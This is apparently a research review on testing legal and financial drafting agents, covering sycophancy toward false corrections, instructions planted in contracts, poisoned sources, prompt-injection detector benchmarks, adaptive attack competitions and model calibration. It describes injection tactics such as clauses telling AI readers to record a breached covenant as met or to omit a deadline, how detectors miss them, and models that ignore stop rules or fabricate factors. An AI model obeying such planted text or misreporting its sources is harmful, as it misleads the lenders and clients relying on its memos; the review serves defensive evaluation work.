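Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but the pattern is uneven. Qwen-3 8B resisted slightly better than Qwen-3 4B, and the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS were almost level. Llama did worst with the correct texts, at 68.0%, so some of its apparent resistance may come from relying less on any document it receives.

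It is debatable whether a drafting agent errs by following an altered text, since it may have been told to rely only on its source bundle. But if the agent remembers that a regulation is no longer in force, it should at least mention the conflict. A client who pastes an outdated regulation into an instruction would create much the same situation.

In *HEV Generative Sandbox*, an AAAI conference paper, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested seven mostly older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, on about 1,000 generated scenarios in each of six fields. An AI auditor checked the replies for harm. The results section reports harmful replies in 28.2% of legal cases and 9.0% of encyclopedic ones, a ratio of 3.13, but the introduction gives legal contexts 2.97 times the risk exposure of encyclopedic tasks.

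Neither ratio measures how often legal documents are wrong, because the auditor looked for harms such as bias, misinformation and help with misuse, and the system built its scenarios around a list of hazards. In the study, the rate of harmful replies also rose from 12.7% with safety-conscious users to 55.0% with adversarial users, but the adversarial users were trying to get around the models' safety rules, unlike a client who has a mistaken belief about a contract.

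### When the user is right

An agent that never changed its position would pass every test of resistance to pressure, but it would be useless for revising documents, because a partner's corrections are often right. Legal decisions also have to respond to the parties' arguments, as Suttle and Lillis (2026) note in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*.

Tests can allow for this by including true corrections. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy and excessive scepticism as separate errors.

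A tester could send a drafting agent the comment "EBITDA is 105, not 120. See note 7" with two versions of the accounts. Note 7 restates the figure as 105 in one version and concerns pensions in the other. Because the comment is the same, the agent can only respond correctly to both versions by opening the note. The tester then subtracts the share of false corrections the agent accepts from the share of true corrections it accepts. An agent that accepts every correction, or rejects every correction, scores zero.

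Some corrections can't be checked against the bundle. If the partner writes that the lender waived the covenant over the phone, the agent would be wrong to ignore this new information. It could put the waiver in the memo as the partner's statement and add that the bundle contains no written waiver. This is probably the best answer available, but a scoring scheme that recognises only "changed" and "unchanged" would have no category for it.

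### From answers to drafts

Most of these studies score a chosen option or a reply in a conversation. DLawBench scores a memo, but its models had no documents to search and didn't revise their work. So we can't treat 62.1%, or any of the other rates, as the share of memos that a partner's mistaken comment would spoil.

The true rate could be lower because a drafting agent, unlike a model answering from memory, can reopen the accounts and point to the figure. It could also be higher. Kamble and colleagues found that models seem worse at declining a writing task than a question, and a request for a memo on remedies makes it harder to answer that no remedy is needed. The error is also harder to spot. A chat user can scroll up to the earlier correct answer, but a client who receives only the final memo can't tell that the agent ever reported something else.

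Three lessons seem likely to carry over to drafting. Tests need a baseline, plain disagreement can matter more than credentials, and one challenge isn't enough. A drafting test could start with 200 source bundles, run each several times with a neutral instruction, and keep only those where the agent reliably gets the covenant right. A single correct memo could be a lucky guess, and if the agent later got the covenant wrong under pressure, the error would look like sycophancy.

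The tester would then run two experiments on those bundles. In the first, which tests false premises, the agent would start afresh with an instruction that assumes a breach. In the second, which tests pressure, the agent would write a correct memo and then receive one of three comments of similar length: a mistaken claim of a breach, a true correction with a page reference, or a harmless formatting request as the matched control. Some runs would end after one comment and others after five, with a simulated partner responding to each new draft.

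Reviewers should score the whole memo, not only the sentence about the covenant. An agent might report the breach that the partner wants and adjust EBITDA to fit, or it might put the correct ratio in a table but contradict it in the summary. The scorer should see only the finished memo and the sources, because AI judges can also change their verdicts under pressure.

Reviewers need to score a memo's recommendation separately, because a model can give advice that assumes a false premise without endorsing the premise itself. In one SPINE conversation, the user claimed that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The judge recorded no collapse because the model never endorsed this as a general truth, but the model advised the user to behave as if it were true. Similarly, a model drafting a memo could report a ratio of 3.5, avoid the word "breach", and still advise the lender to demand early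 repayment.

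## Source documents written to mislead the agent

Unlike a partner or client with a mistaken belief, who still wants a correct memo, the other side in a deal or lawsuit may prefer a wrong one. It also writes many of the documents the agent has to read: the seller drafts the contracts, the borrower prepares the accounts, and opposing counsel writes the brief that needs an answer. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) point out in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* that the untrusted text is the material the agent has been asked to work on. An assistant that sorts email can often skip a suspicious message, but an agent can't review a contract without reading it.

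Planted instructions are also easy to hide in contracts, because contracts are long and full of sentences about what somebody must do. Some clauses may even address AI reviewers for innocent reasons, such as asking that a summary include the agreement's effective date.

There is little evidence so far of parties planting text in real contracts to mislead agents. The clearest case of planted text affecting real drafted documents comes from academic reviewing. *IntraGuard* (2026) reports that the ICML 2026 conference planted text to catch reviewers who used a chatbot to do their reviewing, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. The technique's success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot that ignored the planted text.

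### Instructions, claims of authority and false facts

In the loan example, a borrower that has breached its covenant could hide the breach from the lender's agent in several ways.

| Misleading text | Example in the borrower's documents | Effect if the agent accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | A clause directs AI readers to record the covenant as met | The memo reports compliance, although the accounts show a breach |
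| False claim of authority or scope | A note states that the auditors have already approved the ratio, or that the covenant is outside the review | The memo treats the question as settled or leaves it out |
| False fact in ordinary prose | The accounts give EBITDA as $120 million when it was $105 million | The memo gives the wrong ratio and cites the accounts accurately |

Heimann and colleagues describe planted instructions that dictate a false answer, but also ones that tell the agent to reach no conclusion, omit a topic, or cite only one clause on it. Restricting the citations is particularly hard to spot, because the memo can leave out the clause that matters even though every sentence in it is true and correctly cited.

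A filter that looks for commands will probably miss a false claim of authority, because the claim contains no command. Such claims can also be true, since parties do put terms in side letters and lawyers do accidentally leave drafting notes in finished contracts. A careful agent would report in its memo that the contract refers to a side letter and ask for a copy.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent cites a corrupted source for a false fact, the citation makes the error more credible instead of helping readers verify the claim.

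False facts are also harder to test fairly. If every document in the source bundle gives the same false EBITDA of $120 million, an agent that reports that figure has done its job. The test measures the agent's judgment only if something in the bundle contradicts the figure or the agent can check it against other sources.

### Detecting planted instructions in contracts

Some companies use a detector to block or flag suspicious documents before their AI system processes them. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven such detectors, all small classifiers that anyone can download, on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They divided each contract into chunks, mostly of 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and counted the contract as flagged if the detector flagged any chunk.

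This rule makes false alarms more likely in long documents. The median contract had 13 chunks. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of chunks, and its errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm on about 12% of contracts of that length.

To measure detection, Heimann and colleagues planted nine instructions, one at a time, in 60 contracts from each set. They then compared each detector's score for the altered contract with its score for the original. The measure, paired AUC, is roughly how often the altered version scored higher, and guessing would give 0.5. They also inserted harmless text as a matched control. The table shows six of the detectors and two general-purpose language models prompted to look for manipulation.

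| Detector | False alarms, private contracts | False alarms, public contracts | Paired AUC, planted instructions (private) | Paired AUC, harmless text (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
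| Prompt Guard 2-22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.982 | 0.696 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.000 | 0.642 |

Two detectors, TestSavant and ProtectAI v2, did worse than guessing on the private contracts. Prompt Guard 2-22M had no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. Horizon Labs' detector scored much better, but the last two columns show that it reacted nearly as strongly to harmless insertions as to malicious ones, so it was mostly detecting that someone had edited the contract.

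Heimann and colleagues also wrote a baseline of five simple rules that search for well-known attack phrases. These rules flagged 0.29% of the clean private contracts and none of the public ones, and caught 22.2% of the planted instructions. None of the eleven detectors beat this baseline on both false alarms and detection. The rules still offer little protection, since they missed almost four fifths of the planted instructions.

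Surrounding text seems to be part of the problem, since several detectors recognised an instruction on its own but missed it inside a contract. Others relied on particular phrases, and two of them, PIGuard and ProtectAI v1, did much worse on new instructions that a different AI model wrote without seeing the original list. Seven of the eleven detectors gave an instruction a lower score when it explicitly addressed an AI system, although such wording ought to be a warning sign.

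The language models did far better than the specialised detectors, and caught some of the false claims of authority or scope that the detectors could not distinguish from harmless text. Opus ranked every altered contract above its original. Haiku was close behind, but flagged the harmless request to include the effective date at least 80% of the time. Sending Opus only what Haiku flagged removed the false alarms on the private contracts and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. This combination still missed 10% of the planted instructions, so a near-perfect AUC doesn't mean every attack gets caught.

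All three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract-review vendor. They have no obvious reason to prefer one downloadable detector to another, but others can't check their private contracts. They also built the attacks themselves, and their main results concern a single review question, about service levels. When they changed the subject to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765, so the ranking of detectors is unreliable. They did not test plain false statements or text hidden by formatting.

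The study also measured only whether planted instructions were detected, not whether they affected the resulting document. The drafting agent might harmlessly ignore an instruction that went undetected, and a lawyer who has seen too many false alarms might click past a correct warning and leave the harmful text in place. Measuring how often planted text spoils a memo would require comparing complete drafts, as in the old-certificate example.

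### False facts in finished reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how misleading sources affect an agent's finished documents, although these were general research reports, not legal or financial drafts. They invented one false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. An AI model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion in the style of a paper, news article, blog or social media post, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low authority. None of these supporting documents contained instructions to the agent.

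Zhu and colleagues placed these documents among the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No reports failed without the misleading documents, but 54.7% failed when the search results included a single one.

Adding more documents made little difference. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. Position in the search results barely mattered. This suggests that accurate figures do little to counteract a false one, though a loan file with one audited set of accounts is quite different from the open web.

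Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document appeared before the research began, 44.2% when it appeared partway through, and 85.5% when it appeared just before the agent wrote the report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when the false document appears earlier, later research can challenge or displace it. If this holds for drafting agents, a seller who uploads a misleading schedule on the last evening is more likely to get it into the memo than one who uploads it in the first week.

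Presentation also affected how often reports adopted the false conclusion. With three documents from high-authority institutions, the rate was 61.0% when they were styled as papers and 37.5% when they were styled as social media posts. With papers from low-authority institutions, it was 46.2%. Google's Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial system in the study, was much more sensitive to authority, adopting the false conclusion in 54% of reports with high-authority sources and 8% with low-authority ones. Scepticism about obscure sources won't help much against a borrower's own accounts, which look authoritative because they are the official record.

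Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five AI models with search access all identified it as misleading when asked to check it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro was one of these checkers and also one of the three models that ran the research agents, so the same model could identify a misleading document when checking was its only task and then rely on it while writing a report. The selection also excluded any document that fooled a checker, and those documents might have misled the agents even more often.

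DeepSeek-V4 Pro also wrote the misleading documents and judged the reports. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 99.7% of 300 reports, so the judging is probably not a serious weakness.

Zhu and colleagues then tried two defences with DeerFlow. Without them, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. A prompt telling the agent to treat material as unverified until it had found independent support reduced this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both reduced it to 15–62%, though for one model this was worse than using either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false document again and accept it as confirmation.

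### Articles and trades based on corrupted material

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, tested agents on work closer to financial drafting. One of their test environments simulates a financial newspaper in which several AI agents research, write, review and illustrate articles. The attacks were designed to make the agents produce misinformation, manipulative media or copyright-infringing material.

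| Route of attack in the newspaper test | Models tested | Success rate, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agents works for the attacker | 8 | 42.4–88.9% |
| The attack is in the user's instruction | 6 | 11.6–58.6% |
| The attack is in the output of a tool | 6 | 14.5–58.2% |

Corrupted tool output is the closest match to a bad source document, since agents often read documents through tools. But it carried a planted instruction, not just a false fact. A program scored most outcomes by checking the agents' tool use for the intended action, and the targets included copyright infringement. We therefore can't treat 58.2% as the share of articles that contained a false statement about finance.

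The high success rates for the corrupted agent need careful reading, because Nöther and colleagues corrupted each agent in turn and counted an attack as successful if it worked from at least one position. An attacker who could corrupt only one particular agent would succeed less often. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, are also well behind current ones.

In the newspaper test, adding an agent to monitor messages between the other agents reduced the corrupted agent's successful attacks by about 85% for Llama 70B but only 18% for GPT-4.1.

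Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested subtler material. Their system makes small edits to real financial news that change what it implies, for example by altering a number, a time period, a cause or the company involved. Several of these edits resemble the mistakes Luo and colleagues found in ordinary memos.

Liu and colleagues gave the altered news to an agent trading Bitcoin, using 60 days of data from 2023. False items made up 69.00% of what the agent retrieved, and its decision to buy, sell or hold differed from the clean run on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). A rival method got a larger share of false items retrieved (73.00%) but changed only nine decisions, so retrieving a false document is evidently not enough to change what an agent does.

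AutoRedTrader also favours the kinds of edit that changed the agent's earlier decisions. Without this feedback, it changed 13 decisions instead of 16. The feedback plausibly helps, but a difference of three decisions is weak evidence, especially since some decisions might change between two runs without an attack. The attack also altered the agent's own context to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which the author of a news article couldn't do. Without that part, it changed 14 decisions.

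Attacks that change an agent's trades don't always lower its returns. The agent earned 23.50% with clean news, 22.27% under AutoRedTrader's attack, and more than 39% under each of the three rival attacks. Fake news did clearer damage in *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), where it cut one stock-trading agent's one-month return from 11.59% to 5.26%.

These studies tested trading decisions rather than documents, so they are useful mainly as evidence that small edits to the news can influence an agent. A trade either changes or stays the same, but a memo can keep its recommendation and still get the supporting figures wrong, or add a warning that keeps a careful reader from being misled. The recipient can also check a memo before acting on it. Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 published trading designs both tracked where information came from and checked it against another source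 before acting. A drafting agent would probably benefit from doing both.

### Adversarial probing as a search

Most of the attacks described so far were chosen before the test began. In adversarial probing, the attacker searches for an attack that works, so to interpret the result, readers need to know the attacker's goal, what the attacker knew about the system, how many attempts were allowed, and what counted as success.

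*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 464 participants. They tried to plant text that would make an agent carry out a specified harmful action without revealing it to the user. In one scenario, the text had to make an assistant hide a message about a contract deadline when summarising a user's email. Participants could see the earlier conversation, the exact target action and some of the agent's tools. They could also make many attempts and watch the agent's replies. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed the harmful action and an AI judge found no sign of it in the reply.

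The competition produced 271,588 attempts against 13 models, mostly from late 2025, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

| Model | Attempts | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

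Attackers found a way through in more than a third of the scenarios, even though the failure rate was only 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a chance of over 99% in 1,000.

That calculation treats every scenario as equally difficult, which clearly wasn't the case. If the 12,000 attempts against Claude had been spread evenly across the 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, only about seven scenarios would have had no successful attack. 24 had none, so the weaknesses were probably concentrated in particular situations, although the attempts were not evenly spread. A law firm would care more about whether contract review is one of those situations than about the average success rate.

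*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier competition in which over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, a rate of roughly 3.4%. When the organisers ran a selected set of the attacks, however, most models failed in nearly 100% of the scenarios within ten tries. The selection explains part of the gap, but a skilled attacker would also reuse attacks that had already worked.

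The number of attempts a real seller gets varies, so a single success rate can't describe every situation. The seller usually sends one version of a contract and never sees the buyer's memo. But if the buyer's law firm uses a commercial product, the seller may be able to get the same product, practise on it privately, and send only the version that worked. Negotiations also involve several drafts, and a supplier may send one standard contract to hundreds of customers, each with its own agent.

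### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

A fixed test set takes little effort to run and allows a direct comparison between two versions of an agent. But it measures resistance only to the attacks it contains, and developers may have trained their defences on similar ones.

A detector that blocks fixed attacks may still fail against attacks adapted to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, one of the detectors in the contract study, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack never succeeded, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 28.0% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%, so the result also depends on the model behind the detector. A near-zero rate may have nothing to do with the defence, since the same fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence.

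*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50.0% of the time against adaptive ones. The 40 cases behind that figure were selected because the model was vulnerable, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar pattern in an older model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but success rates rose sharply when testers developed new attacks for it.

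Test results also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus. A vendor that tests a new model with attacks collected against an old, weak one will get a score that overstates the new model's security.

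Adaptive testing can also miss attacks that work. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against planted instructions, reports tests with an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most of the systems, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of safety. A person who knows how lawyers write contracts might have found attacks that worked.

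A reasonable test of a drafting agent would use both methods. A fixed set of altered contracts would show whether a new version of the agent is worse than the last. Testers with legal or accounting expertise would then get a stated number of attempts to make the agent omit or misreport a specific term in its memo, and could read each memo before trying again. An attempt should count as successful only if the finished memo contains the error without a warning, since an agent that quotes the suspicious clause and asks a lawyer to look at it has handled the attack well.

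## Whether the agent signals its own doubt

A wrong statement does less harm if the draft marks it as doubtful, provided the reader acts on the warning. In the loan example, a memo that gives a debt ratio of 3.5 and adds that the figure may come from an old certificate is safer than one that gives only the number. Testers therefore want to know whether an agent has a usable measure of its own doubt, and whether it states that doubt in the draft.

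### Ways to measure doubt

The simplest method is to ask the agent for a probability with each statement. But the probability is also generated text, and it may have little to do with how often the agent is right. In a pilot experiment, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to choose the correct description of a court's holding and state its confidence. When none of the options was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its confidence in those picks averaged 91%.

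Testers can also count hedges such as "may" and "appears", which are useful signals because the reader can see them. But lawyers also use "may" for other reasons, such as to say that a contract permits something. Even refusals are hard to count. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared an AI grader that judged the content of each reply with a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one open model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

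Another approach is to run the same instruction several times and treat any statement that changes between drafts as doubtful. This catches one-off slips but misses errors that the agent repeats, such as copying the ratio from the old certificate into every draft. In the 2026 paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, four leading models each answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, and a model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Subtracting the published scores shows that wrong answers fell from 28–47% of all questions to 9–20%. Of the answers that passed the check, 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 37% of Claude Opus 4.5's were still wrong.

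Testers can check whether an agent abstains by asking for something that the sources don't settle. They also need requests that the sources do settle, because an agent that always abstains would pass the first test.

The remaining method needs token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next piece of text. Some vendors provide them with the output, but many finished products hide them. The probability of the words in a draft reflects doubt about the phrasing as well as doubt about the fact. For example, a model may split probability between "3.5 times" and "3.5x", which mean the same thing. P(True) avoids this problem. The tester shows the model its finished answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the option that means yes. This can still miss an error if the model lacks the information to recognise it.

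### Calibration

If an agent gives 95% confidence to each of 100 statements and 80 are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points. With 100 statements, chance could plausibly move the measured accuracy by about 8 points in either direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

An agent will usually give different levels of confidence to different statements. Testers can group the statements by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

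ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of statements in a group, *n* is the total, *a*ᵦ is the share of the group that is right, and *c*ᵦ is its average confidence. If the agent gave 60% confidence to 50 other statements and 27 were right (54%), the gap in that group would be 6 points. The expected calibration error would be (100 × 15 + 50 × 6) / 150 = 12 points.

In Demir's pilot, GPT-6 Luna had an error of 29 points. Two decision models had errors of 7 and 8 points on the same questions. Decision models are language models adapted to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text.

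An agent that gave every statement 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't help a reviewer find the wrong statements. Even scores that are much too high can be useful for ranking answers. When Demir discarded every answer for which GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was below 90%, wrong picks fell to a level similar to that achieved when a decision model could veto answers. But finding that cut-off required questions with known answers, which a firm using the model on new work may not have.

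### Withholding the least certain statements

If an agent tends to be more confident in its correct statements than in its incorrect ones, it can make fewer errors by giving only the statements whose confidence is above some threshold. This is called selective answering, and it lowers coverage, the share of questions that the agent answers.

Moon measured this trade-off on 500 short factual questions with 12 versions of small open models. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the P(True) scores into realistic probabilities, then let each model answer only when the probability exceeded a threshold. The figures are averages across the 12 versions. The accuracy in the first row follows from Moon's score for a perfect selector.

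| Answer when the probability of being right exceeds | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

A threshold of 0.75 cuts the error rate among the answers given from 53% to 18%, but the models also withhold about 33 of the 47 correct answers they would otherwise have given per 100 questions. Stronger models would probably withhold fewer correct answers, since these small models were wrong more than half the time without the threshold.

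The conversion also has to suit the material. When Moon set it using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another at the 0.75 threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and made so many errors that they would have scored higher by answering none. A firm that calibrates an agent on supply contracts should therefore be cautious about using the same threshold for loan agreements.

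Withholding statements is also more complicated in a memo than in a quiz. If the agent withholds EBITDA because it is unsure of the figure, it should also withhold the debt ratio calculated from it and the covenant conclusion based on that ratio. Leaving out the covenant conclusion hurts the lender far more than leaving out a minor sales figure, but the coverage rate counts each as one statement. It would often be better to keep the statement and mark it as uncertain.

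### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test asks for an appeal deadline, and the model has a 30% chance of getting it right. Under ordinary grading, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing has an expected score of 0.30 and abstaining scores 0, so the model scores higher on average by guessing, and this would be true even if its chance of being right were 1%.

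A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20, so it should answer.

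The grading method can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Ordinary accuracy is 60% for the cautious model and 70% for the guesser. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser's 30 errors reduce its score to 70 − 90 = −20. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they are likely to favor the guesser.

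Kalai and colleagues blame grading for some false statements but trace others to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. A minor court decision that few people have written about may pose a similar problem. Retrieving documents helps only if the search finds the decision, and when it doesn't, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

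Some experimental evidence supports the view that rewards matter. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Training can therefore encourage abstention, but this result doesn't establish that benchmark grading is the main reason current models lack it.

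Other parts of training could be responsible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that training on human judgments can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Moon's results fit this explanation. In all four model families, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between the first round of fine-tuning and the later round that used preferences between answers, by an average of 9.3 points, while accuracy barely changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the explanations as complementary.

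A more fundamental objection is that no language model can be right on every possible input, a result that *The System Hallucination Scale* attributes to Xu and colleagues. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate* responds that a model can still avoid false answers by abstaining. That is correct, but it leaves open how useful such a model would be. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that never hallucinates because it answers only a fixed list of questions and simple sums, and otherwise writes "I don't know".

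Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. This remedy seems more doubtful than the diagnosis. In the 2026 experiment, the four leading models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering. Moon's smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. A high abstention rate can therefore be a response to the wording, so it is weak evidence that the model is weighing the risk of error.

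*I-CALM* (2026) also tested stated payoffs and, according to Moon, found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. That may be useful to a firm that can write its own prompt but can't retrain the model. Still, partners rarely attach a confidence threshold to a request for a memo, and an agent drafting one needs more options than answering or abstaining, such as qualifying a statement, describing a conflict between sources, or asking for a missing document.

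### When no authority supports the point

Demir's main experiment used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The description of the earlier case's holding is missing, and the model has to pick it from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right, and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case. Demir tested six ordinary language models and four decision models.

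The table shows four of the ten. The first column of results comes from combining Demir's accuracy and error figures.

| Model | Picked a wrong holding when the right one was present | Picked a wrong holding when the right one was missing | Declined although the right one was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 38% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24% | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 86% | 2% |
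| Jev (decision model) | 13% | 30% | 26% |

Errors rose sharply when the right holding was missing, partly because any pick was then wrong. Gemini picked a holding in 96% of the items that contained the right one and 38% of those that didn't, so it often detected that the right one was missing. Jev made the fewest wrong picks but rejected about a quarter of the items it could have answered.

When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a second model, pplx-decider, chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. But the share of items sent to a person for review even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. On one item about legal remedies, all six language models chose the same wrong holding.

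*Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tests eight models on a task closer to drafting. Each model received a trade secrets dispute and two earlier cases, all described as lists of factors, such as whether the owner of the secret had taken security measures. The model had to argue for the plaintiff, respond for the defendant and then write a rebuttal, using factors that the cases shared. In 30 of the disputes, neither earlier case shared any factor with the current one, and the models had instructions to write a set phrase and stop.

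GPT-4o did so in 26 of the 30 disputes, Qwen-QWQ-32B in 17 and Llama 4 Maverick in 15. Three models never did. In one reply, a DeepSeek model's reasoning included the rule to stop if there were no shared factors, but the model then argued that two factors were present in both cases.

The models also added more factors that weren't in the case descriptions than they had in disputes with a real basis for argument. For every 100 factors in the case descriptions, GPT-4o-mini added about 12 false ones, up from 3, and Llama 3 8B added 15, up from 8. The rate rose for all eight models, though only from 0.4 to 0.8 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the models not following the instruction, because most of the factors in the unwanted arguments appeared in the case descriptions.

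The two studies give decent evidence that a model will often produce something unsupported when the right authority is missing. They give much weaker evidence for the Sixth Circuit's suggestion that AI is then more likely to invent an authority, because neither study required a model to supply its own citation. Demir's models could choose only real holdings, so their errors were misrepresentations. The extra false factors in the other study are closer to fabrication, but a model that argues from shared factors when there are none can hardly avoid making a false claim.

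### Long memos and misleading sources

Most of these results come from short questions with one right answer, and good calibration there may not carry over to a memo. Even if it did, the agent's confidence in each statement would overstate the reliability of the whole document, because small error rates add up over many claims, as they did in the memo audit. A tester should therefore ask the agent how confident it is in individual statements and in the memo as a whole, and check both.

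An agent's doubt can also depend on work it did badly earlier. A cautious statement like "Not found in the files" is misleading if the agent, like some that Geng and Liu tested, never opened the relevant file. Asking the model how sure it is of the final sentence may not reveal this, so the tester has to compare the claim with the record of which files the agent opened.

Ordinary instructions can remove a model's caution too. Moon trained an open model, OLMo 3, to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was too low. At a stated threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered 1% of questions. After Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered more than 93%. A law firm's house style could easily include a similar instruction.

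An agent can be confident that it read a misleading document correctly without having reason to believe the document is true. For example, it may assign a very high probability to a false EBITDA that it copied accurately from the borrower's accounts. That confidence is justified if it refers only to what the accounts contain, but it does not warn the lender that the figure is false.

The missing-holding test uses a mildly misleading input, since the replacement is chosen to resemble the correct answer. GPT-6 Luna's 91% confidence in its wrong picks is a bad sign. Demir also cites an audit that found Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the question. These results concern a choice between listed options, so they are only indirect evidence about a drafting agent that reads a forged document or a planted instruction.

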